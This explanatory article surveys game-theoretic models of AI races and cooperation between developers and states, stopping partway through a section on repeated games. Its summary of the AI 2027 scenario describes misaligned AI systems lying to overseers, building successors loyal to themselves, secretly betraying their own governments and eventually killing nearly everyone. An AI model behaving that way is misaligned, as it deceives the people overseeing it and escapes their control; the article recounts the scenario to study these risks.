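# Competition and cooperation between AI developers and between states

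## What do competition and cooperation in AI development consist of?

Competition in AI development is the contest between companies, and between the states that host them, to build and use the most capable AI systems. Cooperation is anything these rivals do together to make the contest less dangerous, from telling each other about faults they find to jointly building a single system. Many of those leading the contest say they fear its outcome. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026), and all three companies have built more capable systems since.

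### Who competes, and for what

Here, a developer is a company or public laboratory that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced investments of more than $53 billion to work toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at practically every intellectual task. The capability frontier is the level of the most advanced system that any competitor has built. The competitor that built that system is the leader, and any competitor behind the leader is a laggard.

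States regulate developers, buy from them for their armed forces and decide what they may sell abroad. Some governments and their companies act together more closely than others. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes Chinese firms as representing the interests of a state that often intervenes in them. It also warns that companies can start a race by themselves where a government gives them wide autonomy and ignores the risks. Chip suppliers matter because everyone else depends on them for compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a government with influence over either can slow a rival down. The United States uses this influence when it restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

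AI companies compete for revenue, and coming first may bring more of it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual reasons: a company that leads can keep its methods secret or patent them, its customers find it costly to switch, and it can secure hardware, data and research talent before they become scarce. These advantages reinforce one another, since revenue buys compute and compute attracts researchers. But the paper also acknowledges that latecomers in many markets do better than pioneers, because they copy the pioneer's research and see more clearly what customers and regulators want. The paper's concerns about competition apply only if coming first in AI has some value, but the race need not have an end. A contest to stay ahead indefinitely also rewards speed, especially when the gap between competitors is small.

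For states, the potential gains are also military. The usual argument for an American race to superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman reconstruct it in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), assumes that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. The winner might, for instance, be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. It is doubtful whether two governments are really in this race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only the US government so far appears to promote the idea of one.

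### How much rivals can ask of one another

Companies can agree not to save money or time on safety and still compete for customers and research results, just as airlines can compete on fares without skimping on maintenance. The forms of cooperation differ mainly in what each party has to give up.

Sharing safety findings is the least demanding form of cooperation. A developer that discovers how users trick its model into giving dangerous advice loses little by warning its rivals, whose models probably have the same weakness. Askell and colleagues point to a precedent in the American nuclear industry, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice among their operators.

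Common standards take money and time, because every party must run the agreed tests or reach the agreed level of security before it releases a system. Other industries have a mixed record with such standards. The American chemical industry's self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, has a poorer reputation than the nuclear industry's scheme. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because a government regulator with real sanctions backs the nuclear one.

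Pacing means advancing capability no faster than the means of making it safe, so a developer has to wait whenever safety research falls behind, even if a rival is close. A moratorium, or pause, halts a specified kind of development altogether. Proposals for one may set an end date or a condition for lifting it. An open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it, conditions that might take a very long time to meet.

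In a joint project, the parties stop developing AI separately and pool their researchers and compute. In 2018, OpenAI made a one-sided promise of this kind, saying that if a safety-conscious project came close to human-level general AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and assist it instead.

### Four games for two players

Whether rivals will do any of this depends on what each expects to gain or lose. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between holding back and racing, without knowing the other's choice. Racing means developing as fast as possible and putting speed ahead of safety where the two conflict. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice, with each pair giving the value of the outcome to A and then to B.

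| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in either case. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Defection here means racing while the other side holds back, or breaking an agreement.

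The outcome in which both race is also the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for anyone. A game can have several equilibria. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once both are in one shop, neither wants to leave alone, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

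Neither side can rely on a promise to hold back in this first game, because breaking it gains a point whatever the other side does. Cooperation requires changing the payoffs, for example through a penalty of more than one point for racing, or future dealings valuable enough that neither side wants to spoil them. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026), a collection of AI risks written up as games, describes two rival states with prototypes of autonomous strike drones. Each most wants to accelerate while the other keeps to a limit, and most fears the reverse.

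So far the table leaves out any catastrophe. A shared disaster is one that a single competitor can cause and that harms all of them, the competitor that held back included. The standard example is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain an AI system that acts against their intentions. Let L1 be the expected loss to each player if one of them races, and L2 the expected loss to each if both do. An expected loss is the probability of the disaster multiplied by its cost. If a disaster would cost each side 10 points and racing by one side brings a 15 percent chance of it, L1 is 1.5. (Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent for the risk from racing in their own model, on the strength of surveys of researchers whose uncertainty they acknowledge.)

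Subtracting these losses from the first table shows when restraint is the better choice. Against a rival that holds back, 3 must be more than 4 − L1, so L1, the loss from the danger that one racer creates, must exceed 1. Against a rival that races, 1 − L1 must be more than 2 − L2, so L2 − L1, the loss from the danger that a second racer adds, must exceed 1.

If neither condition holds, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so fear of a disaster does not by itself produce restraint. With L1 at 0.9 and L2 at 1.8, for example, both players would still race, even though mutual racing leaves each with 0.2 instead of 3.

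If L1 is 0.5 and L2 is 3, a lone racer is fairly safe, perhaps because it has no competitor to make it rush, while two racers in a hurry are very dangerous.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 3.5 |
| **A races** | 3.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

This game is called chicken, after the dare in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each player wants to race if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will race. Leaving aside equilibria in which players choose at random, the stable outcomes are the two in which one player races and the other yields. Mutual restraint is unstable, so an agreement to hold back needs penalties, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The players could instead agree on which of them races, and OpenAI's promise to assist a project ahead of it resembles such an agreement. This kind of agreement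 would hold once made, but the player who yields will want compensation, because it gets 0.5 while the other gets 3.5. Without an agreement, each player has reason to convince the other that it will never yield, and if both succeed, both race, which is the equivalent of the drivers crashing.

When L1 is 1.5 and L2 is 2, most of the danger comes from the technology itself, no matter who builds it, and a second racer adds little to it.

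| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Each player prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but prefers to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, but both players prefer mutual restraint. To maintain it, each player needs some way to see that the other is holding back, but neither has to punish the other.

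Finally, let L1 be 1.5 and L2 be 3, so that the first racer creates a serious danger and the second doubles it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 |

Restraint is now the best choice whatever the other player does. Even if the rival races, joining in would lower a player's payoff from −0.5 to −1. No treaty is necessary, provided both sides believe the danger is this large. Players act on the losses they expect, so a government that thinks the risk is invented will act on the payoffs of the first game while its rival acts on those of the last.

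The four games differ in the order of their payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rightly warn against reading more than the order into such numbers. Deciding which order fits a real case is harder than it looks. Cobben and colleagues associate capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Yet when they had a language model match 604 strategic AI risks to six standard games, it found about three plausible games for each risk. They had instructed the model to be inclusive, which inflates the figure, but the ambiguity is real. Disputes over which game two states are playing are often disputes over L1 and L2. Advocates of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, whereas Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma.

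The four tables also treat the players as equals, so they cannot show how the preferences of a leader and a laggard might differ. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, one competitor may be ahead. For some values, the leader prefers to pause while the laggard prefers to race, hoping to overtake a careful rival.

### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues ask what would tip a company towards restraint when it is unsure what its rival will do. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B holding back. Write *a* for A's payoff when both hold back, *b* when A holds back alone, *c* when A races alone and *d* when both race. A should hold back if

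*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Each of the five quantities in this line corresponds to one factor that favours cooperation.

High trust means a high *p*. A developer that lets outside testers examine its models and publishes what they find gives its rivals reason to expect restraint, and they may then show a little more restraint themselves. Distrust spreads in the same way. Shared upside means a high *a*, a large gain from mutual restraint. For example, hospitals and banks might buy far more AI if every supplier had a good safety record.

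Low exposure means that *b* is not too bad, so a company can tolerate holding back when its rivals don't. A developer with a year's lead risks little by spending three months on tests, but one with a week's lead may lose its place. Low advantage means a low *c*. If courts make developers pay for the harm their systems do, a company keeps less of what it gains by rushing out an untested model. Shared downside means a low *d*, so everyone loses heavily when nobody holds back. This could happen if several developers hurry to deploy systems that none of them can control.

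In the trust dilemma above, the formula implies that A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If a fine lowers the payoff of racing alone from 2.5 to 2, A should hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. In the prisoner's dilemma, A should race however much it trusts B, because racing is one point better at every value of *p*. In chicken, greater trust can give A a reason to race, as Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote. With the numbers used here, A should race once it is more than 75 percent sure that B will hold back.

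A shared disaster pushes some factors the right way and others the wrong way. A larger L1 reduces what a company gains by racing alone, but it reduces the payoff of the company that held back by the same amount, leaving that company more exposed. A frightening technology can therefore leave rivals in a trust dilemma, where each would gladly stop but neither dares to stop first.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their formula simplifies how companies behave. It represents cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, although companies can cooperate to different degrees. It also leaves out that companies can neglect safety without deciding to, and that they may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. But real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier than in a one-time game.

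### Two endings of one story

A scenario can show the order in which people learn things and the pressure under which they choose, which a table leaves out. The best-known one is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises. They call it their best guess at one of many possible futures, and have since added that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI that matches people across the board, with their median estimates somewhat later. Its two endings illustrate a choice, but they are not evidence of how such a choice would turn out.

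In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By autumn 2027, its staff have inconclusive evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

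In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. China, falling further behind and frightened by its own experts' warnings, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while they are winning, and the President agrees. Both countries arm themselves with weapons designed by their AI systems. In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace their systems with a common one, but the deal is really between two misaligned AIs, and in 2030 the common system kills nearly everyone.

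In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and starts again from weaker models whose reasoning people can read. The company loses its lead as a result. The President compensates by merging five trailing American developers into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. In the terms of Askell and colleagues, this lowers the exposure of the side that held back.

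Cooperation with China goes much less smoothly, even in this hopeful version. Diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but talks in December 2027 fail because neither government believes that technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty. The US then decides to race to win. The two countries reach a treaty only in July 2028. Their AI systems negotiate it, and the Chinese system secretly betrays its own government in the process. People survive and grow rich under what is in effect an American world government, and a very small group controls the AIs.

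Both endings include a treaty between the United States and China, but in the slowdown ending the Americans stop to make their own system trustworthy before it negotiates for them. Neither ending shows governments reaching a lasting agreement by themselves, and *AI 2027* says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. In July 2026 the same group published its recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It asks the United States and China for a "verified slowdown", Axios reported in *First look* (2026), in which companies in several countries advance slowly and let outsiders see everything except the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, superintelligence arrives in that scenario in 2040, after a decade of work on making it safe.

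## Why would rivals who all fear a disaster still neglect safety?

Developers usually make smaller decisions than the choice between holding back and racing in the tables above. They decide how many weeks to test a model, how many engineers to assign to security, and whether a worrying result justifies a delay. Each precaution slows them a little, and skipping one adds only a little danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out what happens when developers keep trading small amounts of safety for speed, and several later models extend its analysis or relax its assumptions.

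### How small savings on safety add up

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

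A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much worse the team finds a rival's safe success than its own. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible skill to the highest when *μ* is 1, and a fifth as much when *μ* is 5.

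If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 are both completely safe, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is, each wins half the time and has an expected utility of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 0.595 and its expected utility rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The rival has the same reason to cut safety, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. At that level, a disaster is as likely as not, and each team's expected utility is 0.25, half what it was when both were completely safe. Neither team would gain by changing its safety from there, because going down to 0.4 would give it 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238 and going back up to 0.6 would give it 0.405 × 0.6 = 0.243.

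The general result comes from weighing one more small cut, of size ε. It raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because either winner succeeds with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. The gain is therefore ε × *s* × *e* / *μ*. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which happens once in *n* races, so it comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

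*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the right-hand side exceeds 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Extra teams raise the risk because they give each team less reason to be careful. A small cut in safety adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning whether it has one rival or ten, but the team's carelessness does harm only if it wins, which it seldom does in a crowded race. When enmity (*e*) is 1, five teams settle at a safety level of 0.2, so the risk is 0.8. Enmity raises the risk by making it more valuable to beat a rival. If two teams halve their enmity from 1 to 0.5, neither gains from cutting safety, and the risk falls from 0.5 to zero.

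### What teams know about one another

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. The more capable team still ends up with the higher score, so a team wins with probability (*c*/*μ*)^(*n* − 1), the chance that every rival is weaker. Balancing gain and cost as before gives

*s* = *c* / (*e* × (*n* − 1) + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions. They rarely win, so the danger of winning carelessly hardly troubles them, and a cut improves their slim chances by a large proportion. With two teams and *e* = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. At *μ* = 1 the winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 0.67.

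If all teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard must choose a level just below *s* − Δ to overtake it, and would then succeed with about that probability. If the laggard stays behind, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). It gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. If the top two teams are equally capable, Δ is zero and so is the safety level they choose.

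The formulas give these risks of disaster at *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know it is weak can't act on its weakness. At *e* = 1, teams that know their own capability take less care than ignorant teams do, except for the strongest possible team, which takes the same amount. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well has a mixed effect. At *e* = 0.5, a leader with this knowledge takes every precaution once its lead passes 0.5, which happens in a quarter of two-team races. A team that knows only its own capability never goes above a safety level of 0.67 in such a race, so public knowledge lowers the risk from 0.56 to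 0.42.

Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, but it can lower the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of *e* = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once *μ* passes about 3.8. At *μ* = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in these conditions, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. The effect disappears if the teams know each other's capabilities. Going from two teams to five at *μ* = 5 then raises the risk from 10 to 22 percent, because a larger field is more likely to contain a close runner-up.

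Nobody knows what *μ* is for AI, so the direction of these effects is more useful than the numbers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage, merging teams, and building trust between them. They are more cautious about secrecy because it can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

### The capable but frustrated laggard

When capabilities are public, a wider gap between competitors never makes the 2013 race more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find conditions in which a wider gap does increase the danger. They study when competing states will deploy a new technology before learning how to make it less dangerous. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard doesn't use its technology unless it catches up with the leader. But a laggard that is highly hostile and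 not far behind will cut corners on safety to gamble for advantage. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up.

For example, suppose that enmity is 0.8, so that a rival's safe success is worth 0.2 (these numbers are invented, on the same scale as before). A laggard that waits will lose to a careful leader and get 0.2. Suppose that if it deploys an unfinished system instead, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 percent chance of losing to the leader. The expected value of deploying is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 from waiting, so the laggard takes the risk.

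With enmity at 0.4, waiting is worth 0.6 and the gamble 0.5, so the laggard waits. It also waits if enmity is still 0.8 but its chance of winning the gamble is only 2 percent, because the gamble is then worth about 0.16. If the laggard catches up and has an even chance of winning safely by waiting, waiting is worth 0.6. The gamble is worth only 0.46, even if the laggard's better technology has doubled the gamble's chance of winning to 40 percent.

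The 2013 model rules out such a gamble because the leader always wins when everyone knows who is ahead. The difference matters for policies that try to keep a rival behind, such as the American restrictions on chip sales to China. A hostile rival kept slightly behind could be more dangerous than one that is level or has no hope of winning. People seem to react to falling behind in roughly this way. In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players took more risks when they were at a disadvantage.

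### When safer technology invites riskier use

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety research can defeat its own purpose. When competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can encourage them to start. This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when each risky act becomes safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely.

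Suppose a developer can deploy a modest system with a 2 percent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 25 percent chance, and competition makes it willing to accept up to 20 percent for the extra power. It deploys the modest system. Then safety researchers reduce the powerful system's risk to 15 percent, so the developer switches, and the actual risk rises from 2 percent to 15. If the researchers had reduced it to 1 percent, the switch would have made everyone safer. And if competition had already pushed the developer into using the powerful system at 25 percent, even the reduction to 15 percent would have lowered the actual risk.

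The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, opens with the example of a breakthrough that makes many AI systems, but not all, follow human values at little cost to performance. It could help greatly, or it could tempt developers to deploy systems they had been afraid to use. The harm depends on an improvement large enough to change developers' minds but too small to make the new choice safe, so the example is hardly a case against safety research. It does mean that a system's risk in testing is a poor guide to the risk people will actually face.

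### How much a small lead decides

In the 2013 model, a team that leads by a hair is certain to win. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, objects that this is too simple, since a developer that spends less on capability may get lucky and deploy first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built luck into the model. Two states choose safety as before, but state A now wins with probability

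1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where "lead" means A's score minus B's, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives A a 52 percent chance of winning. At *m* = 10 it gives A 73 percent, and at *m* = 50 more than 99 percent.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises a competitor's chance of winning by more. This pattern holds most firmly when states know nothing about each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely indecisive one, and their simulations show the risk falling slightly when decisiveness is very high.

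They also find that races are usually safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sharply cut their precautions. In a very decisive race, close contests are so dangerous that they can outweigh the safety gained when states are far apart. As the race becomes less decisive (as *m* falls), near-equals quickly become more careful, because a small cut in precautions no longer decides who wins. States that know only their own capabilities adjust more slowly, because they expect a sizeable gap with their rival, and luck matters less across such a gap.

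The 2013 result, that public information can be more dangerous than private information, comes from the limiting case in which *m* is infinite. In one set of simulations, with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer below *m* = 6 and private information is safer above it. Even when *m* is infinite, secrecy barely reduces the risk at these values, since the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put it at about 0.49 either way. Secrecy has a clearer advantage when skill matters more, as in the five-team race at *μ* = 5 above.

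Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It greatly increased spending, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had entered the war in the meantime, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness, and their effects can't be separated in this case.

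Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for intercontinental missiles as their example of dangerous secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He offered no proof, but the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans rushed to build their own, and by 1961 they had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Public knowledge of the true numbers might have prevented the rush. But public knowledge started the space race, when the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, revealed Soviet capability to everyone in 1957. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the gap between the two countries, which was large for missiles and small for satellites. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show how it could apply but don't test whether it is right.

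### Why greater fear may not bring greater care

In the 2013 model, fear of a disaster does make rivals more careful, because it lowers their enmity. A state's enmity is what it would lose if its rival won safely, divided by what it would lose in a disaster, with both losses measured against winning. If those losses are 10 and 20 points, its enmity is 0.5. If the state comes to believe that it would lose 100 points in a disaster, its enmity falls to 0.1, although it likes its rival no better. When two such states know each other's capabilities and *μ* is 1, the risk of disaster falls from 0.42 to 0.10.

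*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the loss from a disaster appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so it deters nobody, however large it is. The two models differ on whether a developer's own restraint changes the odds of disaster. If a rival would deploy just as soon and just as carelessly, the expected loss is the same whoever goes first, so only the prize affects the decision. If restraint lowers the odds, the size of the disaster matters again. Officials who believe that a rival will never slow down may therefore accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

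Rivals may also fear a disaster unequally. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a disaster that would be worse for some states than for others, and find that a state that cares more takes fewer precautions when competing with a careless rival than with another careful one. They suggest that democracies are the more careful states, mainly because they try harder to avoid casualties in war. That is weak evidence about AI, but the result holds for any difference in concern, including one between two companies in the same country.

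*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

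Rivals who all fear a disaster may still race because a firm that drops out can be harmed by a disaster that another firm causes. Suppose first place is worth 50 points, a disaster is worth −100 to everyone, and whoever arrives first has a 40 percent chance of causing one. The winner expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10, while a firm that leaves the race to an equally careless rival expects −40. A firm with no rivals would therefore not build AGI, but a firm with such a rival would rather build it first. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, this helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions. Common rules would reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals, so a firm can want them out of self-interest.

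The paper also links the risk to the number of firms differently from the 2013 model. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to devote more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety, so restricting compute could reduce it. The researchers see more promise in limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, and in a public project that puts safety before speed. They also find that a firm can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to move more carefully. These results come from a theoretical working paper, and nobody has measured the critical number for the AI industry.

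### One price for safety, one winner, one choice

All these models assume a tradeoff between safety and speed, and most treat the rate of that tradeoff as fixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states the usual premise that AGI is faster and easier to develop without safety than with it. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute disagrees. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he argues that the pressure to release new AI models has also created powerful incentives to build better tools for aligning AI systems with people's intentions.

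He is probably right about the kinds of alignment that customers notice. An AI system that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so its developer profits from fixing it. Precautions against a rare catastrophe are harder to sell, because customers can't see that they have worked, and people who never bought the product would share the loss. The trade-off in the models fits these precautions much better.

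The rate at which developers trade performance for safety can also change. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who split their spending between safety and performance, and study how the price of compute affects the split. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that capability research can enlarge a developer's safety budget. If each further gain in usefulness is worth less than the last, a developer with a better system can give up more usefulness for safety. This argument applies to a reasonable developer in a hurry, and Redwood Research considers the trade-off a poor model where political feasibility depends mostly on something other than lost usefulness.

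The 2013 model makes another strong assumption, that a single winner takes everything. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a market in which a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy prematurely, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more similar. But firms can also wait to learn from a rival's experience, and then too few enter the market. This resembles the latecomer advantage that Askell and colleagues describe. Where that advantage is strong, rivals have less reason to rush than the 2013 model implies.

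Firms can also agree to make losing less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the 2013 model to firms, which may prefer a rival's success to a disaster that would damage the wider economy. A windfall clause is a company's promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. If the promise gave the losing team a quarter of the prize, winning would be worth 0.75 and losing 0.25, so an enmity of 1 would fall to two-thirds. For two teams that know nothing about capabilities, at *μ* = 1, the risk would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and a promise of a third of the prize would remove it. These reductions depend on the teams believing that the winner would pay.

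The danger grows if the losing side can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which both sides run hazardous tests along the way, so the loser's precautions also matter. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. In the example of two teams with *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if both teams' precautions count equally and the team with the higher score always wins. This version may be closer than the original to a race between developers that each test and release dangerous systems for years.

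The most doubtful assumption may be that each team chooses its level of safety once and can't take it back. Armstrong and colleagues explain their equilibrium as the end of a gradual process in which every team responds to its rivals' latest safety cuts, but their teams never respond to restraint or punish a cut. Real developers release one system after another and watch what the others do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep adjusting their speed as the safe level of capability rises. In that model, the race can go on forever when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high, though pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

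## When can self-interested rivals hold back without being forced?

A developer that releases one model after another can respond to what its rivals did last time, unlike teams in a one-off race. Suppose two developers repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma in the first table above. Each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round, a strategy called a grim trigger. A developer that races first gains one point in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses one point in every round after it (2 instead of 3).

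The truce holds without a court or regulator if both developers care enough about later rounds. Let δ be the present value of a point in the next round, so a point two rounds away is worth δ². Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ), while racing at once is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much when δ is 0.5 or more. The threat is believable because a developer that expects the other to race does best by racing too.

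Slow detection weakens the threat. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheater collects 4 points twice, and δ must be at least 0.71 to deter it, or 0.79 with two extra rounds. A known last round is worse, because neither side has anything to lose by racing in it. Both will race then, which leaves nothing to lose in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out restraint in every earlier round. An end that could come at any time does less damage, because it only makes later rounds less certain.

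Every round of this simple game has the same payoffs, but in AI both capability and danger build up. That can change which game the rivals are playing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two reckless players earn more than two careful ones in any single round, and only the risk accumulated over the whole race can make it better for both to be careful.

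### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no finish line. At every moment, two identical firms each choose a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to make safe, rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time) that may grow with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

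A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. The discount rate *r* measures impatience, or how quickly profits lose value with delay.

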